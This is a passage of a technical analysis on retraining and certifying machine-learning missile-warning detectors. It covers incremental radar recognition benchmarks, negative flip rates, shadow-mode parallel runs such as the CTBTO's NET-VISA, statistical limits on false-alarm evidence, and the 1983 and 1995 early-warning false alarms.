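In *P-SER*, Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe an experiment that resembles the problem of telling warheads from decoys. They used range profiles, which record the strength of a radar return at each distance along the line of sight, from ships and from groups of reflectors that can produce similar profiles. The simulated data had seven ship types and three reflector groups, and the measured data had five ship types and one reflector group. For each dataset, they trained a network on two ship types and then added one class at a time. They tested it on viewing angles left out of training, which is stricter than picking test profiles at random.

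| Method | Protection | Old profiles kept per class | Weights after eight updates (millions) | Final accuracy, ten simulated classes (%) | Final accuracy, six measured classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | Distillation | 0 | 11.2 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| iCaRL | Replay and distillation | 150 | 11.2 | 43.3 | 53.1 |
| DER | New extractors and replay | 150 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
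| DS-AL | Calculated classifier | 0 | 87.6 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| P-SER | Adapters and physical checks | 0 | 12.1 | 81.4 | 76.9 |

P-SER, the researchers' own method, started at 96.3 per cent on two simulated classes and ended at 81.4 per cent on ten. Part of that drop would have happened without any forgetting, because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. The comparison doesn't include a network retrained on all the data, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was forgetting. On the measured data, when P-SER misclassified a ship from an earlier class, it often chose a class added later, as expected when training keeps lowering the scores of old classes.

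P-SER also had an advantage over the other methods because it used the radar's pointing and calibration data to reconstruct each target's rough shape. This raised accuracy from 83.4 to 96.3 per cent before the researchers added any new class, so some of its lead comes from better recognition rather than from remembering old classes. The adapters are a fairer test of memory because the versions with and without them had the same starting point. On their own, the adapters raised final accuracy from 46.6 to 63.6 per cent.

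Wang and colleagues raised their result from 74.5 to 81.4 per cent by adding a separate check on reflectors to the rest of their method. The check runs only when a ship and a reflector group are the two leading candidates, with similar probabilities, and it can only choose between those two. A similar check for warheads and decoys would be useful in a warning system, because testers could list every decision it had changed.

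The most common public test for incremental radar recognition is MSTAR, a set of airborne radar images of ten military vehicles. Researchers often train on four vehicles and add the other six one by one. In this test, the accuracy of *IncSAR* fell from 100 per cent to 99.2, while that of iCaRL fell from 70.9 to 52.7. *Multi-Center Prototype Feature Distribution Reconstruction for Class-Incremental SAR Target Recognition* (2026) followed the same sequence but averaged 89.7 per cent over the stages, against 99.3 for IncSAR. Its accuracy on the four original vehicles dropped by 19.8 points. It too kept the extractor frozen, and a much larger pretrained extractor raised the average only to 91.2 per cent.

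The classifier probably explains most of the gap. In IncSAR, comparing each image with class averages gave a final accuracy of 76.9 per cent with a frozen pretrained network. Also correcting for correlations between the network's outputs raised accuracy to 96 per cent with the same network. The multi-centre method represents old vehicles with synthetic data spread equally in every direction around each centre, which ignores those correlations. This is a reason for a warning programme to try several classifiers before deciding that a frozen extractor can't recognise a new missile.

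Both papers also added targets from other data sets. IncSAR learned four aircraft types first, then three more aircraft, ten vehicles and three ships, and afterwards recognised 93.7 per cent of test images. This may not show that a frozen extractor can handle very unfamiliar targets, because images from different radars also differ in background and resolution, so a network can tell a ship from a tank without learning much about either. Telling a missile from a harmless rocket that closely resembles it would be a harder test.

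The best evidence comparing these methods directly with full retraining comes from radar waveforms, the signals that radars transmit. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested 18 methods on ten tasks, along with plain training on each new task and joint training on all the tasks. GEM, which checks each old task separately, closed 88 to 91 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training. A version that needs less computation, because it uses one averaged check, closed only 21 to 29 per cent. Of the ten best methods after a single pass through the data, eight stored old samples. The methods that penalise weight changes did about as well as one another, and distillation did better than all of them.

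These figures are for an easier problem than missile warning, because the model was given the task each signal came from and had to choose only among that task's classes. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a "major performance gap" to joint training usually remains when the model has to choose among all classes, although it also reports closing that gap.

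### What the public data lack

No public experiment seems to have added missile types one at a time to a detector of infrared launch signatures. Researchers have trained networks to recognise ballistic targets by radar, but generally on a fixed set of classes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) points out that even for ordinary radar images, the available data sets cover too few kinds of target.

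The public sets also have far more examples of each new class than missile engineers would. MSTAR has between 232 and 299 training images of each vehicle, and IncSAR still averaged 97.5 per cent accuracy with only 30 per cent of them, or roughly 70 to 90 per vehicle. But the Hwasong-18 flew only three times in 2023. Each flight yields many infrared images, just as one tank yields many radar images from different angles, but even hundreds of images of one flight don't show how the next will differ. Some researchers study how to learn from a few examples, including in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), but they too test on vehicles.

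The standard MSTAR test also leaves out false alarms, which matters even more for missile warning. Every image shows one of the known vehicles, so the model can mistake one vehicle for another but can't report a vehicle in an empty field. A warning detector has to reject a huge number of fires, flares and glints, and 99 per cent accuracy on known targets doesn't measure how well it does that. The reflector groups in P-SER come closer to testing this, but the researchers had trained the network on those classes too.

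Simulation can fill some of these gaps. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes synthetic MSTAR images made from ready-made 3D models, and warns that the models may differ from the actual vehicles. *CROF-Net* lists the difference between simulated and measured range profiles as a lasting obstacle to radar recognition. The difference could be larger for a foreign missile, because engineers would be modelling a motor they had never examined.

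### Cases the old detector got right

Average accuracy can hide damage to individual cases. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i \ \text{and} \ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of test cases, $y_i$ is the correct answer for case $i$, each $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts the cases that meet the condition.

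Suppose engineers test an old and a new detector on the same 10,000 recordings, and accuracy rises from 98.0 to 98.5 per cent. The new detector corrects 120 of the old one's errors but misclassifies 70 recordings that the old one classified correctly.

| | New detector right | New detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 9,730 | 70 | 9,800 |
| Old detector wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
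| Total | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

The new detector makes 50 fewer errors than the old one, but 70 of its 150 errors (47 per cent) are ones the old detector did not make. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the negative flip impact.

The value of the update depends on which 70 cases they are. If they are scattered among poor recordings of many missiles, the update is probably worth having. If they are 70 of the 100 recordings of one older missile, the detector has nearly lost the ability to detect that missile, even though its average performance improved. Flips among harmless events need to be counted separately. A flip rate of 0.7 per cent among them would mean 700 new false alarms per 100,000 events, compared with only three at the middle threshold in the earlier example.

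The Space Force's "no degradation" criterion could miss such damage if officials applied it only to totals. A drop from 196 correctly identified launches to 195 might mean the update broke one case, or broke five and fixed four. Crews would notice five broken cases more than one, because they learn from experience which reports to trust. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites research in which updates that changed familiar predictions harmed people's trust and the overall result, even when average accuracy might have improved.

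Full retraining may not avoid the problem. The same paper mentions that two models can disagree in this way on a significant number of cases even if they differ only in the random values their weights had before training. Engineers could therefore retrain a detector on exactly the same data and still break cases that used to work.

Adding classes makes matters worse. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained one network on half of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then a new one from scratch on all of them. The new network had full access to the old data, yet on 9.15 per cent of the old classes' test photographs it was wrong where the old network had been right.

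To reduce this, they gave the new classes a head start during training. They added a constant $k$ to the scores of the new classes and nothing to those of the old ones:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + \Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{old class} \\ k & \text{new class} \end{cases}$$

During training, the constant forces the old classes to score higher by a wider margin. The researchers removed it after training, and the wider margins remained. They also distilled from two models, the old one and an ordinary new one trained on all the classes. Negative flips fell from 9.15 to about 6 per cent. When the new network was also larger than the old one, they fell from 6.1 to 3.5 per cent.

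Part of this improvement came from accepting more errors on the new classes. In the better-balanced version of the method, overall error barely changed, but error on the old classes fell from 28.4 to 24.7 per cent. Since half of the test photographs belonged to new classes, error on those must have risen from about 37 to about 41 per cent. A warning programme would face the same trade-off between old and new classes, and the new missile is the reason for the update. Engineers would need to set a minimum detection rate for it before trying to reduce flips among the others.

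*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other kinds of methods for limiting flips. The first sets a maximum flip rate as a condition of training. The second keeps the old model in service and chooses between the two models' answers case by case. A simple rule of the second kind would be to report a launch if either detector reports one. The combined system would catch every launch that the old detector catches, but it would also pass on both detectors' false alarms. If each detector raised three false alarms per 100,000 harmless events and they never coincided, the crew would see six for every 100,000 events.

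An update may cause losses beyond negative flips on ordinary recordings. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that it can also make a model easier to fool, so that the new model fails on a slightly altered input that the old one would have handled. In missile warning, the alterations could come from a country that adjusts its decoys. Radar researchers have started to use these measures too. *HOPD* (2026) counts new failures of this kind in a model that learns from radar images in stages.

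### Does a smaller change deserve a shorter test?

The public American rules described earlier give no clear basis for a shorter recertification when engineers change only 33,000 of a detector's 11 million weights, though it seems reasonable to ask for one.

The experiments also don't support testing the old classes less because an update changes few weights. Ricci and colleagues took a pretrained network, froze everything except its final layer, and added classes from CIFAR100, a smaller set of photographs. Negative flips still reached 7.1 per cent. When they retrained a weaker network completely on the same photographs, the rate was 14 per cent, but that network made more errors of every kind. A fairer comparison divides each rate by what it would be if the old and new models made their errors independently. Freezing then helped only somewhat, as the final-layer update produced 42 per cent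 of the expected flips and full retraining produced 52 per cent.

A better basis for choosing tests would be which labels an update can change. After engineers add a row to a table of averages, testers only have to look for tracks whose label has changed to the new type. A recalculated classifier, an adapter and a retrained network can all change any label to any other, so they need a test on every known missile and on the full range of harmless events. Testers might reasonably skip the earlier image processing if it hasn't changed.

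Changing fewer weights would not speed up approval much, because replaying an archive already takes little time. Independent evaluation, the trial period and the official decision take longer, and a smaller update would not shorten any of them much.

For the same reason, incremental training would do little to reduce the update lag. In the multi-centre experiments on MSTAR, the fastest methods took less than a minute per update on one graphics processor, and the slowest took 3.5 minutes. An operational detector would take longer to train, but even a week would be short compared with the 267 days between SBIRS Block 20's first test and its acceptance.

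Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If engineers keep a patch of 64 by 64 pixels around each object, at two bytes per pixel and 100 images per track, a million tracks take up about 0.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Full satellite images would need far more space. In 2016, Air Force testers replayed recordings of earlier events, so the Air Force has at least some of the material.

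Accuracy losses can also accumulate over repeated incremental updates. Wang and colleagues taught their network the same ten simulated classes in eight small updates and in two large ones. P-SER finished at 81.4 per cent after eight updates and 88.7 per cent after two, and every other method in the comparison also did better with two. A programme that added each new missile incrementally as it appeared could therefore lose accuracy by updating often. Full retraining avoids this because it starts afresh each time. It also lets engineers correct old labels and remove bad recordings, whose effects they can't easily undo in a network already trained on them.

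Full retraining may not teach the network to detect a new missile with only three recorded flights. In an archive of 10,000 recordings, those flights make up 0.03 per cent of the training data, so missing all three barely raises the network's total training error. Engineers can count each flight many times during training, but the network may then memorise those three and miss a fourth that looks different.

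Incremental methods make more sense where the archive is incomplete or off limits. A contractor might be allowed to hold a trained detector but not the intelligence recordings it was trained on, or an ally might share a model but not its data. The recordings of an older missile may come only from retired satellites. In a crisis, engineers might add a row to the table for the new missile within a day and retrain the whole detector later.

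If the archive is available, engineers can combine full retraining with the methods for reducing flips. They would train on all the recordings, use distillation to keep the new detector close to the certified one on cases the certified one gets right, and limit negative flips separately for each missile type and for harmless events. The programme office would need to keep the old detector in working order, along with the exact recordings testers used to approve it.

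## Running a new detector in parallel with the certified one

A retrained detector that passes every test on old recordings can still fail on live data. Engineers can check for this at little risk by running it in shadow mode, where it analyses the same live data as the certified detector but crews see only the certified detector's reports. A few weeks of this should expose a retrained detector that often mistakes fires for missiles or can't keep up with the data. Showing that it raises fewer than one false alarm a year takes about three years. A new missile may also fly too rarely for shadow mode to show much about whether the retrained detector will catch it.

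The Space Force does not appear to have said publicly whether it tests detectors this way. The best-documented parallel runs of machine-learning systems come from hospitals and from the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests.

### How shadow mode works

For a warning satellite, engineers would copy the data stream before the certified detector processes it and send the copy over a one-way link to a separate computer running the new detector. The new detector needs the raw images because the certified detector's tracks would omit any dim plume that the certified detector had discarded as background.

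The new detector writes its reports to a log that is not connected to the crews' displays. Another program matches the two detectors' reports by time and place and lists the disagreements, such as a launch that only one reported or a missile they classified differently. Analysts then judge each case from radar tracks, launch notices and later intelligence, ideally without knowing which detector made which report.

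The disagreements also indicate roughly how stale the certified detector is. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, suggests fitting a simple model to recent data and comparing it with the one in use. If the new model does much better, the world has changed. If both do badly, the fault may be in the data or the labels.

Replay and trial periods use the candidate differently.

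| | Replay | Shadow mode | Trial period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings | Live | Live |
| Crews work with | The certified detector | The certified detector | The new version, with a way back |
| Time to cover a year of data | Perhaps days | A year | A year |
| Can reveal | Errors on past events | Errors on current data and at live speed | How crews use the new reports |
| Harm from a bad version | None | None, if the isolation holds | A false or missed warning |

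Running the new detector in shadow mode can't replace a trial, because nobody acts on its reports. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that a silent run can estimate how many alerts a model will raise, but staff who later agree with most of those alerts may be relying on the model too much. The old system can still run beside the new one during a trial, as it did in FORGE's, according to Oxford (2024) in *Space Systems Command Completes Key Software Upgrade for OPIR Monitoring at FORGE*.

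*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing and deploying safety-critical systems in this order: offline tests, simulated stress tests, replay, shadow mode, limited live use and full deployment. For missile warning, limited live use could mean running the new detector on one satellite's data, or for a less critical user, before it supports strategic warning.

### Why replay is not enough

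Hospitals call shadow mode a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. *The silent trial* describes a 2022 case in which a model predicted a type of kidney obstruction in infants. The model scored 0.90 on earlier data, where 1 means that it ranks every affected infant above every unaffected one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On live patients, the score fell to 0.50. The researchers found that the mix of infants' ages and of left and right kidneys affected had shifted, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent data sets.

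A change of image format could easily affect a missile detector too, for instance when a new generation of satellites enters service. A replay would not reveal the problem if every recording came from the old satellites.

Live running also tests speed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on updates to AI agents of the kind that control robots. Isolated tests found 60 per cent of the faults detected, and shadow mode found the other 40 per cent. Some updates made the software keep retrying failed actions, a fault that appeared only under live timing. The proportions would differ for a missile detector, but a detector can fall behind in the same way. In Britain's Project Bluebird, AI air traffic controllers failed a simulated trainee exam run in real time. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the project's Richard Cannon blames a lack of processing power and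 considers the agents' design sound.

### Eight years beside the old program

The longest relevant parallel run is at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which monitors for nuclear explosions with seismic, underwater and atmospheric sensors. A program from the 1990s called Global Association groups signals by the event that produced them, and analysts correct the resulting list of events. A newer program, NET-VISA, does the same job with a probability model fitted to lists that analysts have corrected.

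In July 2017 the organisation began running NET-VISA in parallel with the old program on the same signals. At first, two analysts tried out its results. From January 2018 all the analysts looked at NET-VISA's additional events after reviewing the old program's list. By then NET-VISA was no longer running purely in shadow mode, because it could add events to the final bulletin, though it could not remove any that the old program had found.

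| July 2018 to July 2019 | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the final bulletin that the program found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Program's events that did not match the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed 14 per cent of the bulletin's events, compared with 30 per cent for the old program, and a smaller share of the events it reported had no match in the bulletin. But it reported about 16 per cent more events, so the number of unmatched events rose by about 9 per cent, though some of these were real events too small for the bulletin. A warning programme should therefore compare the number of false alarms as well as the percentages, since a new detector can improve on both percentages and still give crews more false alarms to reject.

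In a 2021 test, NET-VISA formed some events that did not meet the centre's definition of an event, and enforcing the definition reduced its performance. In 2025 member states' experts agreed to make NET-VISA's list the analysts' starting point, according to CTBTO (2026). This was about eight years after the parallel run began, though the organisation spent part of that time improving the program.

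The version they approved also learns differently. In the parallel run, NET-VISA relearned most of its seismic settings every week from the previous 60 days of data. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that learns from five to ten years of data and then keeps its settings for a year or longer, for consistency. Keeping the settings fixed would also suit a certified detector. If they change every week, each week's results belong to a slightly different version, and no version builds up a long record.

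The CTBTO had a much easier statistical task than a missile warning programme. Its automatic list contained about 150 events a day in 2013, nearly all of them natural, so analysts could compare the programs within weeks. But the nuclear tests it exists to find are very rare. To check that NET-VISA would not reject an explosion in a place with few earthquakes, the developers looked at a replay of data from 2013, which included North Korea's third nuclear test. The evidence from the signals far outweighed the penalty for the unusual location.

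### What a clean run proves

Suppose a candidate raises no false alarms during a shadow run. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The highest rate that the run does not exclude with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

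| Clean run | Highest false alarm rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1 a day |
| 30 days | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 3 years | 1 a year |
| 30 years | 1 a decade |

A detector that raises a false alarm once a week on average would get through 72 hours without one about two times in three. If one false alarm occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so it takes nearly five years to show that the rate is below one a year. Engineers in other fields have the same problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

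The assumption that false alarms occur at a constant rate is doubtful. Sunlight reflects off clouds towards a satellite only at certain angles, which change with the season. Such reflections caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, and a parallel run in June might not have revealed the weakness.

For detection, what matters is the number of launches. If a detector misses a fraction $m$ of a new missile's launches, it catches $n$ in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

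$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the new detector catches all five launches, its miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent. Catching ten out of ten would lower that limit to 26 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent would take 59 launches without a miss. These limits assume that the launches are independent. If the five launches were two groups of near-identical tests, they would count as only two trials, and the limit would be 78 per cent.

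Engineers usually know something before the first live launch, though. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, combine a test record with a partial belief and calculate the worst case consistent with both. Suppose earlier tests have made an assessor 90 per cent confident that the candidate misses at most 1 per cent of the new missile's launches. The assessor has no idea how bad it might be otherwise. After five successes, the probability of catching the sixth launch is at least

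$$\min_{x} \frac{0.9 \times 0.99^6 + 0.1\,(1-x)^6}{0.9 \times 0.99^5 + 0.1\,(1-x)^5} \approx 0.983$$

where $x$ is the miss rate if the assessor is wrong. The worst value is about 18 per cent, because a much worse detector would probably have missed one of the five. If the assessor were only 50 per cent confident at the start, the result would be 94.1 per cent, and the possible chance of a miss would more than triple, from 1.7 to 5.9 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on how well the assessor can justify the starting belief.

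Salako and Muhammad also warn that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers cautious methods that don't assume independence.

Showing that a candidate is better than the certified detector takes much less data than proving that its error rate is very low. If the two disagree on 20 harmless events, the certified detector might have wrongly reported 15 of them and the candidate five. If they were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the candidate would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. *A Virtual Experiment to Quantify Gains in Explosion Monitoring Techniques* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers measured a baseline and then the gains or losses from new algorithms. But a candidate can beat the certified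 detector on ordinary fires and still have a rare fault that causes a serious false alarm.

### Faster evidence and what it assumes

Archives are the quickest source of test data. If a candidate processes ten years of recordings without a false alarm, the formula excludes rates above 0.3 a year. This limit holds only if the recordings contain the raw data, future fires and glints resemble past ones, and engineers neither trained the candidate on the recordings nor chose it because it did well on them.

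Engineers can test the candidate on the new missile by adding simulated launches to a copy of the live images, which contain real clouds, glints and sensor noise. They calculate the plume's brightness over time, adjust it for the atmosphere and the viewing angle, and blur it as the satellite's optics would. They could insert 1,000 launches in a week, and if the candidate caught them all, its miss rate on such launches would almost certainly be below 0.3 per cent.

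Real launches may look different from the simulated ones. If a fraction $q$ of real launches look like none of the simulations, and the detector might miss all of those, then

$$m_{\text{real}} \le (1-q)\,m_{\text{sim}} + q$$

Engineers can reduce $m_{\text{sim}}$ by running more simulations, but they can learn about $q$ only from real flights or better intelligence about the missile. They can at least weaken the assumption by varying the simulated plume. If the candidate still detects launches at half the expected brightness, overestimating the brightness by up to a factor of two should do little harm.

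Evidence about the old detector might also count towards the new one. The Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) lists data from fielded legacy systems among the sources that testers can use for a starting belief. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that using the old system's data this way can mislead even when the new system is certainly better.

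In an invented example, the old detector is equally likely to miss none or half of a certain kind of launch. Five successful detections nearly rule out the worse case and leave a 1.5 per cent chance of missing the sixth launch. The new detector is better, and is equally likely to miss none or a fifth. But a detector that misses a fifth of launches is much more likely to detect five in a row than one that misses half, so after five successes the new detector's chance of missing the sixth is 4.9 per cent. An assessor who reused the old detector's starting assumptions would wrongly put that chance at 1.5 per cent.

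Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, identify a condition under which an old version's record is good evidence for a new version. The assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one must not depend on how good the old one is. If that confidence is 95 per cent, a long enough clean record for the old version makes the assessor about 95 per cent confident that the new one meets the requirement, even before it has run. Under a weaker assumption, confidence in the new version can fall as the old one's clean record grows, because an excellent old version is harder to match.

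A retrained network may not meet this condition, since retraining can make it fail on cases that the old network got right. Engineers can meet the condition for missed launches by passing on every report from either detector, or for false alarms by passing on only the reports on which both agree.

### Rules for promotion and fallback

The programme office should write down the conditions for promoting a candidate before the shadow run starts. Otherwise it can choose a favourable moment to stop. A detector that averages one false alarm a day has only a 5 per cent chance of running for a given 72 hours without one. But a year contains 121 separate 72-hour periods, and at least one is almost certain to have no false alarms.

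The rules might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Subject | Condition for promotion |
|---|---|
| Version | Any change to the weights or threshold restarts the run |
| Length | One year, to cover every sun angle |
| False alarms | None serious enough to reach national leaders, and no more minor ones than the certified detector |
| Known missiles | No launch lost that the certified detector caught |
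| New missile | Every live flight detected, and 98 per cent of inserted launches at half the expected brightness |
| Speed | Reports no later than the certified detector's |

Requiring a one-year run leaves crews relying for that year on a detector that may miss the new missile. The office could shorten the run and rely more on replay to cover the other seasons. It could also show crews the candidate's reports of the new missile early, labelled as unconfirmed, while they still rely on the certified detector for everything else. That would be limited live use and would need approval as such.

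Hospitals have no standard for silent trials that missile warning programs could adopt. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that methods still vary and formal guidance is lacking, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project to write that guidance.

Once the new detector is promoted, the old one should run in shadow mode to reveal launches that the new one misses. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when its inputs are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits. Under such a rule, a warning detector could be suspended after any confirmed launch that only the old version detected.

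Engineers can work out how often a limit would be crossed by chance. If the new detector averages one false alarm a year, it will raise two or more in the same month about once in 300 months, so two in a month would almost certainly mean something was wrong. A single false alarm would occur by chance in 8 per cent of months, but a serious enough one would still justify going back.

Going back to the old detector also restores its blind spot for the new missile. A more careful fallback rule would have crews use the old version for known missiles but still receive the new version's reports of the new missile, marked as doubtful, unless those reports were the reason for going back.

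### What shadow mode leaves out

Live data contain no nuclear attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles. A detector that follows one test flight perfectly could lose tracks or slow down when 200 plumes appear at once. Engineers can test for this by inserting a simulated mass attack into the copied data.

The need for expert labels can also slow a parallel run. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a London children's hospital hid a model's predictions of how long heart patients would stay from its clinicians, then compared them with the outcomes of 1,052 admissions. The hospital only had to wait for the patients to go home to learn the correct answers. By contrast, a faint hot spot over a remote region may never be labelled with certainty. Labelling can also take experts a lot of work. In the nuclear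 test monitoring data used by *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), analysts had rejected more than 58 per cent of the automatic events.

If analysts review only the events on which the two detectors disagree, they save work but miss errors that both detectors make. They should therefore also check a random sample of the events on which the detectors agree. Even then, they won't find a launch that both detectors missed unless a radar or another source reports it.

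The candidate's output can also reach the live network, as a simulated target did in March 1980 when a radar under test set off a conference at NORAD. The danger is greatest when engineers insert a simulated mass attack, because a good candidate will then report a mass attack to crews. A one-way link keeps the candidate's reports from going back along the data feed. Engineers should also give its messages a format that the operational computers reject, in case somebody connects the log to the wrong line.

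## Satellite and radar confirmation as protection against a faulty or outdated detector

A new detector that has passed its shadow run and trial can still raise a false alarm or miss a launch. Warning crews then depend on a different kind of sensor to expose the error. If officers treat an attack as confirmed only when satellites and radars both report it, a false alarm caused by a bad update to the satellite software probably won't convince them on its own. But this rule doesn't help when an outdated satellite detector misses a launch, because officers can't confirm a launch that the satellites never reported.

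### Two kinds of evidence, minutes apart

Dual phenomenology, which means checking satellite warnings against radar, works because infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile plume to a satellite, but it gives no radar return there. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the directive that assigns missions to the US warning units, describes the satellites and radars as separate systems and states that the satellites' data "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Soviet planners chose the same combination in 1972, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002).

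The satellite and radar reports arrive far apart in time. A satellite can detect a missile about a minute after launch, once the missile has climbed out of the lower atmosphere. A radar cannot detect it until it rises above the radar's horizon. The early US radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*. The US still has warning radars in these places, and the curve of the Earth limits them in much the same way.

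| Minutes after launch | Intercontinental missile aimed at the United States |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Satellite software reports a launch |
| 3–5 | Motors stop and the plume disappears |
| About 15 | Radar detects the missile |
| About 30 | Impact |

Waiting for the radar uses up about 13 of the 28 minutes the satellite report provided. Submarine-launched missiles leave less time. Podvig puts their flight from the North Atlantic to Moscow at 17 to 22 minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that such an attack could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after a radar first detected it.

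A radar's failure to detect missiles before about minute 15 is not evidence against the satellite report, because real missiles would still be below the radar's horizon. A radar alarm, however, can be checked against the satellites immediately, because they should already have reported the launch by the time a radar detects a missile.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), viewed American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Each could watch the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

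The military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, although no more than two satellites were working at any time that year. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, lasted more than 100 days. Podvig found that until 1981 the satellites' orbits were too far west to watch the operational missile fields. They were probably observing American test launches from California instead. By mid-1982 seven satellites were in position and the system went on full combat duty, although it still had software problems.

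Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The software reported a missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control station south-west of Moscow, judged the report false because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles and he did not trust the new system.

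Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* reports that he flagged it as a false alarm, which suggests that he did tell somebody. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars, which would have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Forden and his colleagues put the delay between a satellite warning and radar detection of American land-based missiles at tens of minutes, so the radars can only have reassured Petrov after he had made his first judgment.

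Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat rather than admit that the system had been rushed into service with flaws, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Moscow research institute. Oko's history supports his view, since the full constellation had watched the missile fields through only one earlier autumn. Forden thinks this alignment may never have occurred before. Earlier years of observing from the wrong orbits would not have exposed the fault because the angles were different. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections properly.

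In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, which viewed the missile fields from a second direction. Forden presents this as a response to the false alarm, but by Podvig's dates the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981, before the alarm, for a later type of satellite. The alarm may still have hastened the move, because the satellite sent in 1984 was an Oko, the earlier type. The second viewing direction made sunlight much less likely to cause false detections on every satellite at once. The new satellite also used an infrared sensor, however, so it did not add a different kind of evidence. It is unclear what engineers changed in the software.

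False alarms are more common early in a new warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016). Oko's false alarm came about a year after full acceptance, and NORAD's 427M computers produced theirs after two months. Two cases don't establish a rate, but they are consistent with the first year of use revealing conditions that testers never tried. Every retrained detector goes through this early period again.

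### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

In the next well-known case, radar triggered the alarm and satellite data contradicted it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket was bigger than any launched there before.

Forden and his colleagues reconstructed why the rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine missile. Its first two stages fell away before they could rise into the radars' view. The third also burned out below the horizon, but momentum carried it into view behind the rocket, about as far back as a Trident's discarded first stage would be. The fourth stage matched a Trident's speed and height, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the point where a Trident would. It was heading away from Russia, but across the path that American land-based missiles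 would take to Moscow. An attacker could explode a warhead there to blind the radars before the main attack.

The three researchers are nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at these signs. If so, the software worked as designed, but its information about harmless rockets was out of date. More than 600 smaller rockets had flown from Andøya. Distribution shift can therefore cause both false alarms and missed detections, so engineers have to keep up with new research rockets and space launchers as well as new missiles.

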